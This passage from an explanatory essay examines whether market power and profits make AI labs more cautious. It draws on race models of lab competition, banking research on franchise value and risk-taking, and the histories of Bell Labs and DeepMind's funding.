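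In Gan's model, a lab loses only its expected share of the industry's value in a catastrophe, and that share shrinks as more labs compete. In the main version, the hazard each lab takes into account shrinks as well. A company that considers only its own market value would behave more like Gan's labs, while an executive who fears dying in the catastrophe would behave more like Polborn's players. Polborn's players also lose only competitive strength when they restrict their technology. Safety in that model doesn't use staff or computing power, so splitting resources among more firms can't leave each one with less for it.

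The result describes the safest stable outcome, but there is always a worse one, in which every player drops all restrictions. That outcome is stable because no single player can reduce the danger by reimposing its own restrictions. If the contest is decisive enough, it is the only stable outcome, even if the prize is tiny compared with the loss.

### Why a more decisive prize makes labs hurry

Models that differ on the effect of more rivals agree that the risk rises with what a lab loses by arriving late. In Gan's formula, κ measures that loss. It is high if customers stay with whoever arrives first, because a month's delay then takes away much of a lab's chance at the prize, and low if customers can easily switch to a later model. With three labs, halving κ lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. Halving π, the prize's share of the industry's value, has the same effect because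 the hurdle depends on κ times π.

This supports the view that the hope of a moat drives the race, since commoditization would lower both numbers. But the base value, which every lab keeps even if it loses, also matters. If each lab's base value doubled while the prize stayed the same, the hurdle would fall from 8.3 to about 5.8 percent. A moat that protects all the frontier labs from newcomers, such as the cost of computing power, could slow the race by raising what each lab keeps if it loses, while a moat that only the winner gets would speed it up.

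Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms release a model instead of how fast they develop it. Two firms each choose between releasing at once and testing privately for a period first. If a released model proves unsafe, the firm can withdraw it. A firm that releases first keeps a larger share of the market, and the bigger this advantage, the more likely the firms are to release too early. In one version of the result, each firm releases early only because it expects the other to, and both could have waited.

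Their model also complicates the case for commoditization. Premature release is more likely when the two technologies carry similar risks, because an early release pays best when both turn out to be safe and the firms share the market. If labs converge on the same methods, their AI models may become interchangeable and carry similar risks. Customers would then care less which one they used, which would reduce the advantage of moving first, but the similar risks would make early release more tempting. When the danger is greater, the problem can reverse, and firms wait for a rival to test the market.

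### If labs published every finding at once

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published all its capability findings immediately. The labs would then share one frontier, so extra research by any lab would bring forward every lab's arrival date equally. No lab could get ahead, and the contest would disappear.

The unshared hazard would disappear too. Each lab's research would move the shared frontier, and so every lab, by one Nth of its effort. That fraction cancels out because it applies to both the time saved and the hazard added. Each lab would then compare the whole value of a month with its own discount rate and adopt the same hurdle as under a common rule. In the three-lab example, research would fall to 0.06 percent of computing power. If the contest were removed but the labs kept separate frontiers, it would be 0.33 percent.

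Real publication falls well short of this limiting case. A lab that delays publication keeps its head start during the delay. A lab that keeps some findings private has a reason to speed up again, and foreign rivals can use whatever it publishes. An open-weight release is partial publication at best, since a developer can release a model's parameters while keeping secret the methods that produced it.

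The model also leaves out some drawbacks of publishing. Gan defines the catastrophe as AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, so the calculation excludes the harm that criminals could do with published findings. In the model, labs also keep their base value and their chance of the prize after giving away their discoveries. In practice, a lab that published everything might lose much of the income that pays for its safety research.

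### Safety audits and restraint by one lab

In September 2026, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race. The hurdle contains no term for audits, so each lab would gain as much from speeding up as before.

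The audits could still reduce risk by making labs do more safety research, but the labs would offset part of the benefit. When every lab raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the value of a month's delay falls, and racing labs increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent, the maximum possible. The chance of catastrophe drops from 75 to 53.6 percent. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1 percent.

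Gan's example also suggests a limit to the idea that margins pay for safety. A fivefold increase in the safety share reduces the risk by 21 percentage points, slightly less than the 26 points from making the contest half as decisive. More money for safety research helps, but less than the size of the increase would imply if the labs remain in the same race.

One lab holding back also achieves little. If a single lab cuts its capability research to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. This lowers the risk to 57 percent, achieving about a quarter of the improvement from binding all three. UChicago Harris reports, more hopefully, that competitors should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model of N labs, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than N(N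 − 2) times a lab's base value, and otherwise they speed up. That threshold is 3 for three labs and 8 for four, so a lab with more rivals needs a larger prize at stake before its restraint slows them.

### How far to trust the calibration

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe are judgments taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chooses κ to match. Discounting and unshared hazard together explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent hurdle, so the contest must account for the rest. The model shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, but not that real labs face one that strong.

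The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing the unshared hazard first leaves only 39 percent due to the contest, and the average of the two is 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average drops to 44 percent, so the unshared hazard becomes the larger cause.

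When the risk is below about 12 percent, labs choose to spend more than half their computing power on research whatever the value of κ, because discounting and unshared hazard are enough to push them past half. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median risk estimate is 5 to 10 percent. Anyone who accepts those estimates can explain why labs race without assuming a large prize.

Two further assumptions in this model matter for moats. The first is that safety knowledge builds up with time, which is the only reason slowing down reduces risk. Otherwise, delay would only prolong exposure to the risk, and neither racing labs nor a common rule would slow development. The second is that labs earn nothing from customers during the race, so the model can't test whether steady profits make a lab patient. It therefore leaves out the effect that Han and colleagues found, in which current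 income outweighed the prize in a long race.

### When competition rewards safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competition can make companies spend more on safety. In the paper's model, several downstream firms build products on one provider's AI. For example, competing travel agencies might use the same chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it is fined.

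The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safe, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can then pay for more safety training on their own data before competing for customers. Safety work reduces a firm's costs from accidents, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from rivals. The firms as a group gain nothing from taking each other's customers, so they spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. With five firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that a reduction in one firm's accident costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the industry.

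Adding competitors doesn't always make products safer, because each firm sells less in a crowded market and so saves less by preventing accidents. In the formulas, with the same similarity of 0.5, a firm's incentive to invest is about a third weaker with five firms than with two. The provider's incentive grows as firms enter, since one improvement to its model benefits every customer. Overall safety therefore tends to fall as the first few firms enter and to rise once there are many.

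The provider may still spend too little on safety, because it pays the full cost but shares the benefit with its customers through fee negotiations. With flat subscription fees and equal bargaining power, it keeps half the benefit. Greater bargaining power never lowers its investment and may raise it, which supports the argument for moats. If AI models became interchangeable, customers could threaten to switch, and the provider would presumably keep less of the value of making its model safer. However, Tsoy's main theoretical model has only one provider, so it isn't a direct test of competition between labs.

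Tsoy disagrees with Gan and with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues because Tsoy models a different kind of harm and competition. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and studies ordinary accidents, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which hurt the firm that caused them. A firm that prevents such accidents gains an advantage over its rivals. In the other papers' race models, a catastrophe hurts everyone, and a lab that reduces the danger falls behind. Tsoy's firms also divide a market instead of racing to be first, and safety training doesn't delay their products or make them less useful.

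A frontier lab faces both kinds of competition. A company that buys the lab's model will pay for fewer embarrassing mistakes, but it has little reason to pay for two extra months of tests against a disaster that would affect its competitors equally. Rivalry between labs could therefore increase their spending on reliability while shortening their tests for catastrophic risks, and a single figure for safety spending would not show the difference.

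## What do banks show about profits and caution?

Gan's race model leaves open whether a profitable firm becomes careful because it has more to lose. Economists have studied that question in banking for decades. Like a frontier lab, a bank can take a risk that pays well if it succeeds and hurts other people if it fails.

### The condition for staying prudent

Franchise value is the present value of the future profits a firm loses if it fails or loses its licence. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, worked out how much franchise value a bank needs before it will behave prudently. In their model, a bank takes deposits in each period and either makes prudent loans or gambles. A successful gamble earns more than prudent loans, but gambling has a lower average return because its losses are so large. If the gamble fails,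 the bank cannot repay its depositors, the government's deposit insurance pays them, and the supervisor closes the bank.

Let P be the profit from prudent loans in one period, G the expected profit from gambling, θ the chance that the gamble succeeds, and δ the value today of a dollar earned one period later. A prudent bank earns P in every period, so it is worth P ÷ (1 − δ). A gambling bank reaches the next period only if its gamble succeeds, so it is worth G ÷ (1 − δθ). The prudent bank is worth at least as much when

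G − P ≤ (1 − θ) × δP ÷ (1 − δ).

The left side is the extra profit from gambling for one period. On the right, 1 − θ is the chance that the gamble fails, and the rest is the franchise value. The bank therefore stays prudent if the extra profit is no larger than the chance of failure times the franchise value.

A hypothetical bank has $100 million in deposits and none of its own money invested. It can make prudent loans that return 8 percent, or take a gamble that returns 11 percent nine times in ten and otherwise loses half the money, for an average return of 4.9 percent. A dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. The bank must pay depositors 3 percent interest if it has few competitors and 7 percent if it has many.

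| $ million | Deposits cost 3% | Deposits cost 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit from prudent loans | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected yearly profit from gambling | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Extra profit from gambling | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Franchise value | 45 | 9 |
| Franchise value × 10% chance of failure | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| The bank's choice | Prudent loans | Gamble |

The two banks have the same loans and can take the same gamble. Competition changes the choice mainly by cutting the franchise value to a fifth. It also makes the gamble slightly more attractive, because a bank that fails never pays the higher interest it promised. With these numbers, a bank needs a yearly profit of at least $2.7 million to stay prudent.

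Regulators usually respond by making banks hold more capital, which is the bank's own money and is lost first if its loans go bad. Hellmann and colleagues point out that this also weakens banks' reason for caution, because capital is expensive and the expense lowers future profits. Suppose the bank paying 7 percent must add $10 million of capital that costs it 12 percent a year. The extra profit from gambling falls from 2.6 to 1.8, but the expected loss of franchise value also falls, from 0.9 to 0.5, so the bank still gambles. If banks care enough about the distant future, the expected loss falls by more than the extra profit, and a higher capital requirement makes gambling more tempting. Hellmann and colleagues therefore recommend combining capital rules with a ceiling on deposit interest, which protects profits directly. Licences that limit entry also raise franchise value, but they leave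 banks free to outbid one another for deposits.

The model assumes that a supervisor closes a failed bank immediately, but supervisors have often been slower. A bank that has lost its own money but remains open has no franchise value left to protect, so it may take ever larger risks in the hope of recovering, which economists call gambling on resurrection. Hellmann and colleagues cite research documenting this behaviour and give an estimate of $180 billion, or 3.2 percent of GDP, for losses from the American savings and loan crisis.

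### American banks as their protection wore away

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why American deposit insurance worked well for most of its fifty years and ran into serious trouble only in the early 1980s. Banks had always paid a fixed rate for the insurance whatever risks they took, which rewarded recklessness. Keeley argued that banks had been careful in order to protect their valuable charters, his term for what Hellmann and colleagues call franchises, and that as competition increased, the charters lost value and banks had less reason to be careful.

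Keeley measured charter value as the ratio of the market value of a bank's assets to their value in its accounts. Investors who pay more than the accounting value are paying for future profits. The average ratio fell sharply in the 1970s and recovered only partly by the mid-1980s. His 1988 working paper describes data on 85 large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1970 to 1986. Keeley linked the decline to riskier assets and less capital and, according to Hellmann and colleagues, to more bank failures.

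The timing fits the theory, but it is hard to separate cause from effect in Keeley's evidence. Investors pay less for a bank they already consider reckless, so a low market value may partly result from risk. Inflation and interest rates also changed a great deal over those years. The theory needed a test in which competition changed for reasons unrelated to the banks.

### Why market power could make banks riskier

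Banks compete for borrowers as well as depositors. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) argued in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that economists had overlooked how competition for borrowers affects risk. A bank with market power charges more for loans, and borrowers who owe more choose riskier projects.

Suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose between two projects. The safe one pays $120 for certain. The risky one pays $132 half the time and nothing otherwise. If it pays nothing, the business goes bankrupt and the bank loses its money. At 5 percent interest, the business keeps $15 from the safe project and an average of $13.50 from the risky one, so it chooses the safe project. At 12 percent, it keeps $8 from the safe project and an average of $10 from the risky one, so the higher rate leads it to choose the risky project, which makes the loan riskier for the bank.

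The two theories can both be right at different levels of competition. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) combined them and found that the link between competition and bank failure can be U-shaped. When a bank with a monopoly gets its first competitors, loan rates fall, borrowers choose safer projects and failures become rarer. But lower rates also reduce the interest on good loans, which covers banks' losses on bad ones. Once enough banks compete, this effect is larger and failures become more common again. The turning point varies between economies, so the theory does not give one best number of banks for all of them.

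Boyd and De Nicoló called the evidence available in 2005 "mixed". Boyd, De Nicoló and Jalal (2010) studied two very different samples of banks and found in both that banks were less likely to fail where competition was stronger. Borrowers in those markets were also less risky, as the theory predicts. But these are comparisons across markets, and stable banking may attract competitors.

### Towns on either side of 6,000 people

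In the late nineteenth century, the founders of an American national bank had to put up at least $50,000 in capital in a town of up to 6,000 people and $100,000 in a slightly larger one. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) used this rule as a natural experiment in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*. When a new census put a town just over 6,000, the capital needed to open a bank there doubled, while very similar towns just under 6,000 kept the old requirement. The rule applied only to new banks, so any change in how existing banks behaved had to come from a change in the competition they faced or expected.

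The researchers collected the balance sheets of every national bank from 1867 to 1904 and followed the towns for a decade after each of the censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890. Towns that crossed the population threshold gained about 0.25 fewer banks on average over the next ten years, a large effect when most towns had only one or two. Existing banks in those towns increased their lending by 12 to 15 percentage points less over the decade, held more capital relative to their assets, and were less likely to fail. Carlson and colleagues estimated in a 2019 version of the paper that the failure rate was about 5 percentage points lower, and in the published version they put the difference at about 8.

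Those estimates are large compared with the 4 percent average failure rate in the 2019 version. They make sense only if banks near the cutoff failed unusually often, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"* (Calef, Chzhen and colleagues, 2023) reproduced almost all of the analysis. Most results held up in further checks, but several lost statistical significance without the top and bottom 1 percent of values.

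There was no central bank, deposit insurance or prospect of a bailout at the time, so subsidized insurance cannot explain why banks less protected from new competitors took more risk. Existing banks also changed their lending as soon as a census was published, before any competitor could have arrived, even in towns where the number of banks stayed the same. Carlson and colleagues conclude that the less protected banks were lending more to keep newcomers out.

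A cautious bank is safer partly because it lends less, and this hurt the towns. Ten years later, the areas with higher barriers had lower farm output per person and, from 1880, less manufacturing investment.

### Two answers from American deregulation

For most of the twentieth century, American states kept out banks from other states. They removed these barriers in an uneven series of agreements between 1982 and 1995. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2023) uses this unevenness to measure how much new competition each bank faced. When California opened its market to banks from Arizona, for example, a bank in southern California faced more new competition than one in the north, because expanding nearby is cheaper. The paper could therefore compare banks in the same state and year, which removes the effect of a local recession or a change in state law.

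A 2017 version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues covers 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. When the competition a bank faced rose from low (the 25th percentile) to high (the 75th), its share price volatility and its average loss on its worst trading days both rose by about 50 percent. Profits and charter values fell, and banks lent more to new customers and moved into less traditional business. These changes all fit the franchise value theory. However, share prices measure the risk that investors see, and a bank can have a volatile share price without ever failing.

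*Competition and Bank Stability* (2018) also studies American deregulation but reports the opposite. As barriers to entering urban markets fell, banks became less likely to fail and had fewer bad loans. Their profits rose, which the paper gives as one reason for the greater stability.

Both studies found that profits and safety moved together, which supports part of the theory, although their results differ on whether competition lowered profits. But good managers could have both raised profits and avoided bad loans, even if franchise value had no effect on their choices. Researchers who pooled dozens of studies find that competition has a negligible effect on financial stability on average. The cleanest evidence, from the nineteenth century, supports the franchise value theory in small towns with one or two banks, but it does not establish that protecting profits makes every kind of bank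 safer.

### What a lab would have to lose

Applying the condition from banking research to AI labs is an extrapolation. A lab that skips safety tests saves money but raises its chance of a disaster. If it cares only about profit, it will run the tests when they cost less than that added chance multiplied by the franchise value it would lose.

The hypothetical lab described earlier gave up between $0.8 billion and $3.5 billion by testing a model for two more months. The next table shows how much the tests would have to reduce the chance of disaster to be worth that cost to the lab. The franchise values are invented.

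| Franchise value, and how often a disaster destroys it | Testing costs $0.8 billion | Testing costs $3.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion, every time | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| $100 billion, one time in four | 3.2% | 14% |
| $20 billion, every time | 4% | 17.5% |
| $20 billion, one time in four | 16% | 70% |

The lab with the larger franchise will pay for tests against risks a fifth as large as those the lab with the smaller franchise will pay to test for, which is the strongest point banking theory offers in favour of moats. But even that lab ignores most of the harm. If a disaster would cost other people $1 trillion, a 0.8 percent chance of it is an expected loss of $8 billion, ten times the cost of the cheaper round of tests. A larger franchise reduces this difference but does not remove it.

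The rows for each franchise value differ by whether the lab survives the disaster. In Hellmann and colleagues' model, a failed gamble always closes the bank, because the supervisor revokes its licence. AI labs have no such licence. A company whose model helped a criminal shut down a hospital might pay damages, lose some customers and stay in business. How much it paid would depend on liability law, including the limited liability that protects its shareholders. The threat of these losses also weakens if nobody can trace the harm to a particular model, or if the harm appears years after the managers responsible have left.

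As in the race models, a disaster at one lab could destroy the others' businesses, perhaps through a public backlash against AI. That risk lowers the franchise value each lab can protect by being careful. If the well-protected bank in the banking example has a 10 percent chance each year of losing its franchise because of someone else's failure, its franchise value falls from $45 million to about $21 million, and its expected loss from gambling falls from $4.5 million to $2.1 million. The $2.2 million in extra profit from gambling now slightly exceeds that loss. A lab with high margins and reckless competitors could likewise find that taking more risk is worthwhile.

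### Insurance, capital and inspectors

AI labs have no insured depositors who will lend to them at the same rate whatever they do with the money. Their investors can lose everything, so they have a reason to ask about risk, but much less reason to ask about harm to outsiders, which costs them money only if the company has to pay for it. The nineteenth-century banks took more risk under competition even though they had no deposit insurance, and Hellmann and colleagues obtained the same qualitative results in a version of their model that left it out. So the absence of deposit insurance is a weak reason to expect labs to be careful.

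A lab's cash reserves could serve the same purpose as bank capital if victims of a disaster could claim them. Anthropic's large reserves would then give it a lot to lose. But no rule requires a lab to hold reserves in proportion to the danger of its models, and Anthropic needs much of its money for computing.

Banks are also easier to supervise than AI labs. Supervisors can compare what a bank owns with what it owes, and a bank that owes more is insolvent. There is no equivalent calculation for whether a model is safe. A lab can pass every available test and still release something dangerous, which makes it harder to close a reckless lab before it does harm. A lab with little income and no realistic chance of catching up could therefore gamble as failing banks do, with no supervisor able to stop it.

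The theory about borrowers applies more loosely to AI labs. If a lab with market power raised its prices, some customers might switch to cheaper models with weaker safeguards. The lab's own products would be no more dangerous, but more people would use risky ones. How much this matters depends on how quickly cheaper models match the abilities that make the leading model dangerous.

### Profits that depend on the next model

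The largest difference between a bank and a lab is that caution can itself put a lab's future profits at risk. A bank in Hellmann and colleagues' model is certain to keep its franchise if it makes prudent loans. A lab that delays its next AI model may lose customers to a competitor.

The condition can be extended to include this. Call the chance that racing leads to a disaster p, and the chance that waiting lets a competitor take the business a. For a single decision, the lab waits if

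extra profit from racing ≤ (p − a) × franchise value.

A lab with the well-protected bank's figures has an extra profit of 2.2, a franchise value of 45 and a 10 percent chance of disaster. If waiting carries a 2 percent chance of losing the franchise, the right side is 3.6, which exceeds the extra profit, so the lab waits. At 6 percent, the right side falls to 1.8 and the lab races. At 12 percent, it is negative, and a larger franchise value strengthens the lab's incentive to race.

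A lab still trying to secure a durable lead is in this position, and the nineteenth-century banks were in a milder version of it. They expanded their lending, and apparently took more risk, to keep competitors away from profits they already had. A lab's profits may be even less secure, because the leading lab changes so often. If losing first place costs a lab only a few sales, it is in much the same position as a small-town bank that the census had just protected from new competitors. But if the lab would lose its best customers for years, high profits are no reason to expect it to wait.

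## Did monopoly profits pay for patient research, from Bell Labs to DeepMind?

For most of the twentieth century, the American telephone company AT&T's profits did not depend on its next invention, unlike the income of a lab that relies on its next model. AT&T used some of those profits to run Bell Laboratories, where researchers invented the transistor and the solar cell. Google had a similar source of money in search advertising when it bought the AI lab DeepMind in 2014. Both companies paid for research that took years to earn anything, but there is much less evidence that the money went to safety.

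### How telephone subscribers paid for Bell Labs

In the 1970s AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, supplied more than 85 percent of local telephone service in the United States and 82 percent of telephone equipment, according to Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*. The local Bell companies paid AT&T a share of their revenue under licence contracts, and AT&T spent part of it on basic research at Bell Labs. Western Electric, the subsidiary that made the equipment, paid for much of the development work. Regulators set telephone prices to cover approved costs plus a permitted return, so subscribers ultimately paid for the research. A rival without a laboratory could not undercut those prices, because the Bell companies controlled the local lines it needed to reach customers.

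AT&T could also wait for returns because its own operating companies bought the equipment it developed. As late as 1982, they got 92 percent of their telecommunications equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary. A researcher could spend ten years on a better telephone switch, confident that AT&T would still own a network to put it in.

Work at Bell Labs has earned nine Nobel Prizes and four Turing Awards, the highest honour in computing. It is hard to tell how much AT&T's money contributed to this success. According to *The dream of bringing back Bell Labs*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, nobody has settled how much of it came from luck and how much from the way AT&T organized the labs.

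### When AT&T had to share its patents

In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust lawsuit by accepting a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement that required it to license all its existing patents for free and confined it to telecommunications. AT&T could therefore earn little from an invention like the transistor outside the telephone business, but it kept funding basic research for decades.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on the free Bell patents with later inventions that built on closely matched patents from other owners. The decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In telecommunications, a free patent was of little use to a manufacturer if the Bell companies would not connect its equipment. A 2017 version of the paper put the overall increase in follow-on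 inventions at 17 percent and attributed it mainly to young and small companies.

The monopoly's research was therefore worth more to the public once other companies could use it. The same is true of safety research, since a method for detecting dangerous behaviour in one lab's models prevents more harm if every lab can use it.

### More inventions after the breakup

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, accusing it of using its local lines to shut out competitors. AT&T settled in 1982 and gave up its local companies at the start of 1984. They became seven independent firms, and many people worried about the future of Bell Labs.

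Watzinger and Schnitzer counted patents by American inventors in 232 technology fields where Bell had been active before the lawsuit. They compared these with 6,144 related fields where Bell had done little or nothing. The two groups followed the same trend until 1982. From then until 1990, inventors filed about 19 percent more patents a year in the Bell fields than the comparison predicted, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 percent. Other companies accounted for the whole increase. Inventors also patented in about 7 percent more distinct subfields, which Watzinger and Schnitzer take as a sign that Bell had tried too few approaches. A single lab doing most of the world's safety research could have the same weakness.

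The Bell System's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year, a fall of 24 percent, compared with a weighted average of IBM, Kodak and General Electric chosen to match Bell's earlier record. IBM makes up about half of that average, and the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. If IBM patented more freely afterwards, the estimate overstates Bell's decline. The successors' important patents, those in the most cited tenth for their field and year, rose by about 16 a year from a base of 42.5.

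Long-term research also survived the first years of competition. Watzinger and Schnitzer quote a 1989 *Fortune* article reporting that AT&T had raised its research and development budget from about $2 billion to $2.7 billion and still spent about a tenth of the labs' budget on basic research. But Ian Ross, the president of Bell Labs, told the magazine that ideas were becoming products about 30 percent faster and that he noticed more urgency in the building. Telephone customers gained from the faster development, but at a frontier lab, some of the time saved could have gone to safety tests.

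This evidence stops in 1990, too early to show the long-run effect on Bell Labs. Its researchers did work between 1982 and 1990 that later won four Nobel Prizes, but they did it in an institution the monopoly had built. Patents are also a poor measure of basic science, which often leads to none.

### Why a monopolist may leave an invention unused

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms with some market power drive technical progress because they can pay for research out of profits and expect to keep enough of the gains to make it worthwhile. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because the product partly replaces the monopolist's existing sales, which economists call the replacement effect.

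Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year from its product, and a better product would earn $150 million and make the old one obsolete. The monopolist would gain $50 million a year by developing it, while a newcomer would gain $150 million. If the research costs the equivalent of $80 million a year, only the newcomer would do it.

But if the newcomer is going to develop the product anyway, the monopolist has to choose between $150 million and nothing, so it has as much reason to invest as the newcomer. Schumpeter's argument is mainly about whether a firm can afford research, and Arrow's is about whether the firm benefits from it. A monopolist that feels safe may have plenty of money but little reason to use what its researchers find.

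AT&T suppressed at least one invention to protect its phone business. Clarence Hickman developed an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they expected customers to make fewer calls if they feared being recorded. Watzinger and Schnitzer see the rise in important Bell patents after the breakup as a sign that the replacement effect had been holding the company back. Similarly, Kodak engineer Steven Sasson built the first digital still camera in 1975, but the company made its money from film and was slow to sell digital cameras.

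AT&T hid the answering machine to protect its revenue, not its customers. An AI company with a secure market lead might release new technology slowly for the same reason, which would look like restraint from outside. But a company with that motive could also shelve a safety improvement that reduced sales, and the motive would give it no reason to delay a dangerous product that did not compete with its existing ones.

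### Large companies withdraw from science

Bell Labs was one of many corporate research laboratories, most of which have since shrunk. *The decline of science* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) used data on the finances, scientific publications, patents and acquisitions of large American companies, and found that these companies withdrew from science between 1980 and 2006. They concentrated on developing and selling existing knowledge, and looked to universities and start-ups for new ideas. Research came to add less to a company's own value, although its inventions still depended on science.

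In a 2019 paper with Jungkyu Suh, which Noahpinion summarizes, the same economists described companies spending more of their research budgets on preparing products for market as universities took over more of the early research. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, found that patents cited novel science less often as large firms withdrew from science, especially the physical sciences. These correlations don't establish why companies left science. Competition may have squeezed them, universities may have been doing the work for them, or shareholders may have wanted quicker returns.

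The breakup study and the research on corporate science are compatible because an industry can produce more patents while each company in it does less science. Whether that decline matters depends on who takes over the early work. Universities could do much of the physics, but much safety research needs unreleased models and a lot of computing power, which few universities have. If commoditization led AI labs to cut this work, outsiders would find it hard to replace.

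### Google's money and DeepMind's losses

BusinessLIVE's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020) reports that Google bought DeepMind for £400 million. Google could easily afford the price. A US court ruled in 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, the business that brought in most of its profits.

DeepMind sold its research services to other companies in the Google group, so its income depended on what they agreed to pay. Its 2017 accounts show income of £54 million and expenses of £334 million. The table gives income and expenses through 2024.

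| Year | Income from the Google group, £ million | Administration expenses, £ million | Difference, £ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54 | 334 | −280 |
| 2018 | 103 | 568 | −465 |
| 2019 | 266 | 717 | −451 |
| 2020 | 826 | 780 | +46 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | +111 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | +71 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 | +136 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,114 | +211 |

DeepMind borrowed from the Alphabet group, which includes Google, to cover its losses. In 2019 a Google subsidiary in Ireland waived repayment of those loans, according to DeepMind's accounts. Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) put the debt at £1.1 billion and DeepMind's loss for the year at £476.6 million. That loss was less than 2 percent of Alphabet's $34 billion profit in 2019. Few independent companies could have lost that much year after year without a product to sell.

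DeepMind's surpluses after 2020 came from fees that other Google companies paid for its research, not from sales to the public. These fees had replaced loans from Google. In DeepMind's accounts for 2021, income rose by £539 million and expenses by £474 million. The accounts also became a poorer guide to how much research DeepMind was doing. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 attributes that year's fall in expenses to lower charges from the rest of the group, and notes that other Alphabet companies employ all the staff.

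Google never gave DeepMind the kind of security that AT&T had. The 2024 accounts mention a written assurance of financial support for at least twelve months, and Bloomberg reported a similar promise in 2020. Accountants ordinarily look a year ahead, so Google may well have intended to pay for much longer. But DeepMind's patient research still depended on a parent company that could decide to stop funding it.

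### From autonomy to the race with OpenAI

In May 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure. DeepMind's leaders had asked for one for years, arguing that a single company should not control powerful AI. DeepMind kept its funding but did not get the power to decide how to use its own discoveries. That power would have mattered most if Google ever wanted to move faster than DeepMind thought was safe.

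OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than five months later, Google announced it would merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. According to DeepMind's 2023 accounts, the merger was meant to accelerate progress in AI. Google also changed its release and testing practices.

The merged lab became more secretive. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months, and that its researchers found it harder to get approval to publish. Before ChatGPT, Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and OpenAI then used it to compete with Google.

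Control moved again in 2026, when Google was transferring the direction of its AI work from London to Silicon Valley, according to *Financial Times* reporting summarized in a Greek article, insider.gr's *Google*. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind and until then its chief executive, became Alphabet's chief scientist, with a less operational role at the lab. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, took charge of the AI unit and its Gemini models and now reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to the article, Google wanted to replace a culture of scientific research with a business built on AI products to compete better with OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reported Kavukcuoglu's view that AI's growing ability to improve itself was speeding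 up Google's development and helping Gemini catch up with its rivals.

Google had plenty of money when it made these changes. Alphabet's profit rose from about $60 billion in 2022 to about $100 billion in 2024. But ChatGPT had given people another way to look things up, which threatened the search business behind those profits. Google was now like Arrow's monopolist when a newcomer is about to launch the better product. It had the money to be at least as patient as before, but much less reason to be.

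### How much of the money reached safety research

Safety research resembles long-term science in some ways, since it may take years to produce anything useful and rarely brings in revenue. But a company that pays for long-term science will not necessarily pay for safety. Some of Bell Labs' work made machines more reliable. Richard Hamming, for example, published the first practical error-correcting codes there in 1950, which let a computer find and repair certain mistakes in its own data. AT&T gained directly from this work because its large network was full of machines that made mistakes. The work is more like making a chatbot accurate than preventing a disaster that would mostly harm people outside the company.

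DeepMind's early money did pay for some research on the wider problem. In 2017 its researchers and OpenAI's jointly published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which describes a method for teaching an AI system goals that are hard to write down. People watched pairs of short video clips of the system's behaviour and picked the one they preferred. The researchers trained a second model to predict those choices and used its predictions as the system's reward. They presented this as a step towards safe AI. Companies later used versions of the method to train chatbots, and it helped DeepMind's rival OpenAI build ChatGPT. The project supports the claim that patient funding can produce safety research, including research with commercial uses that nobody could count on at the start.

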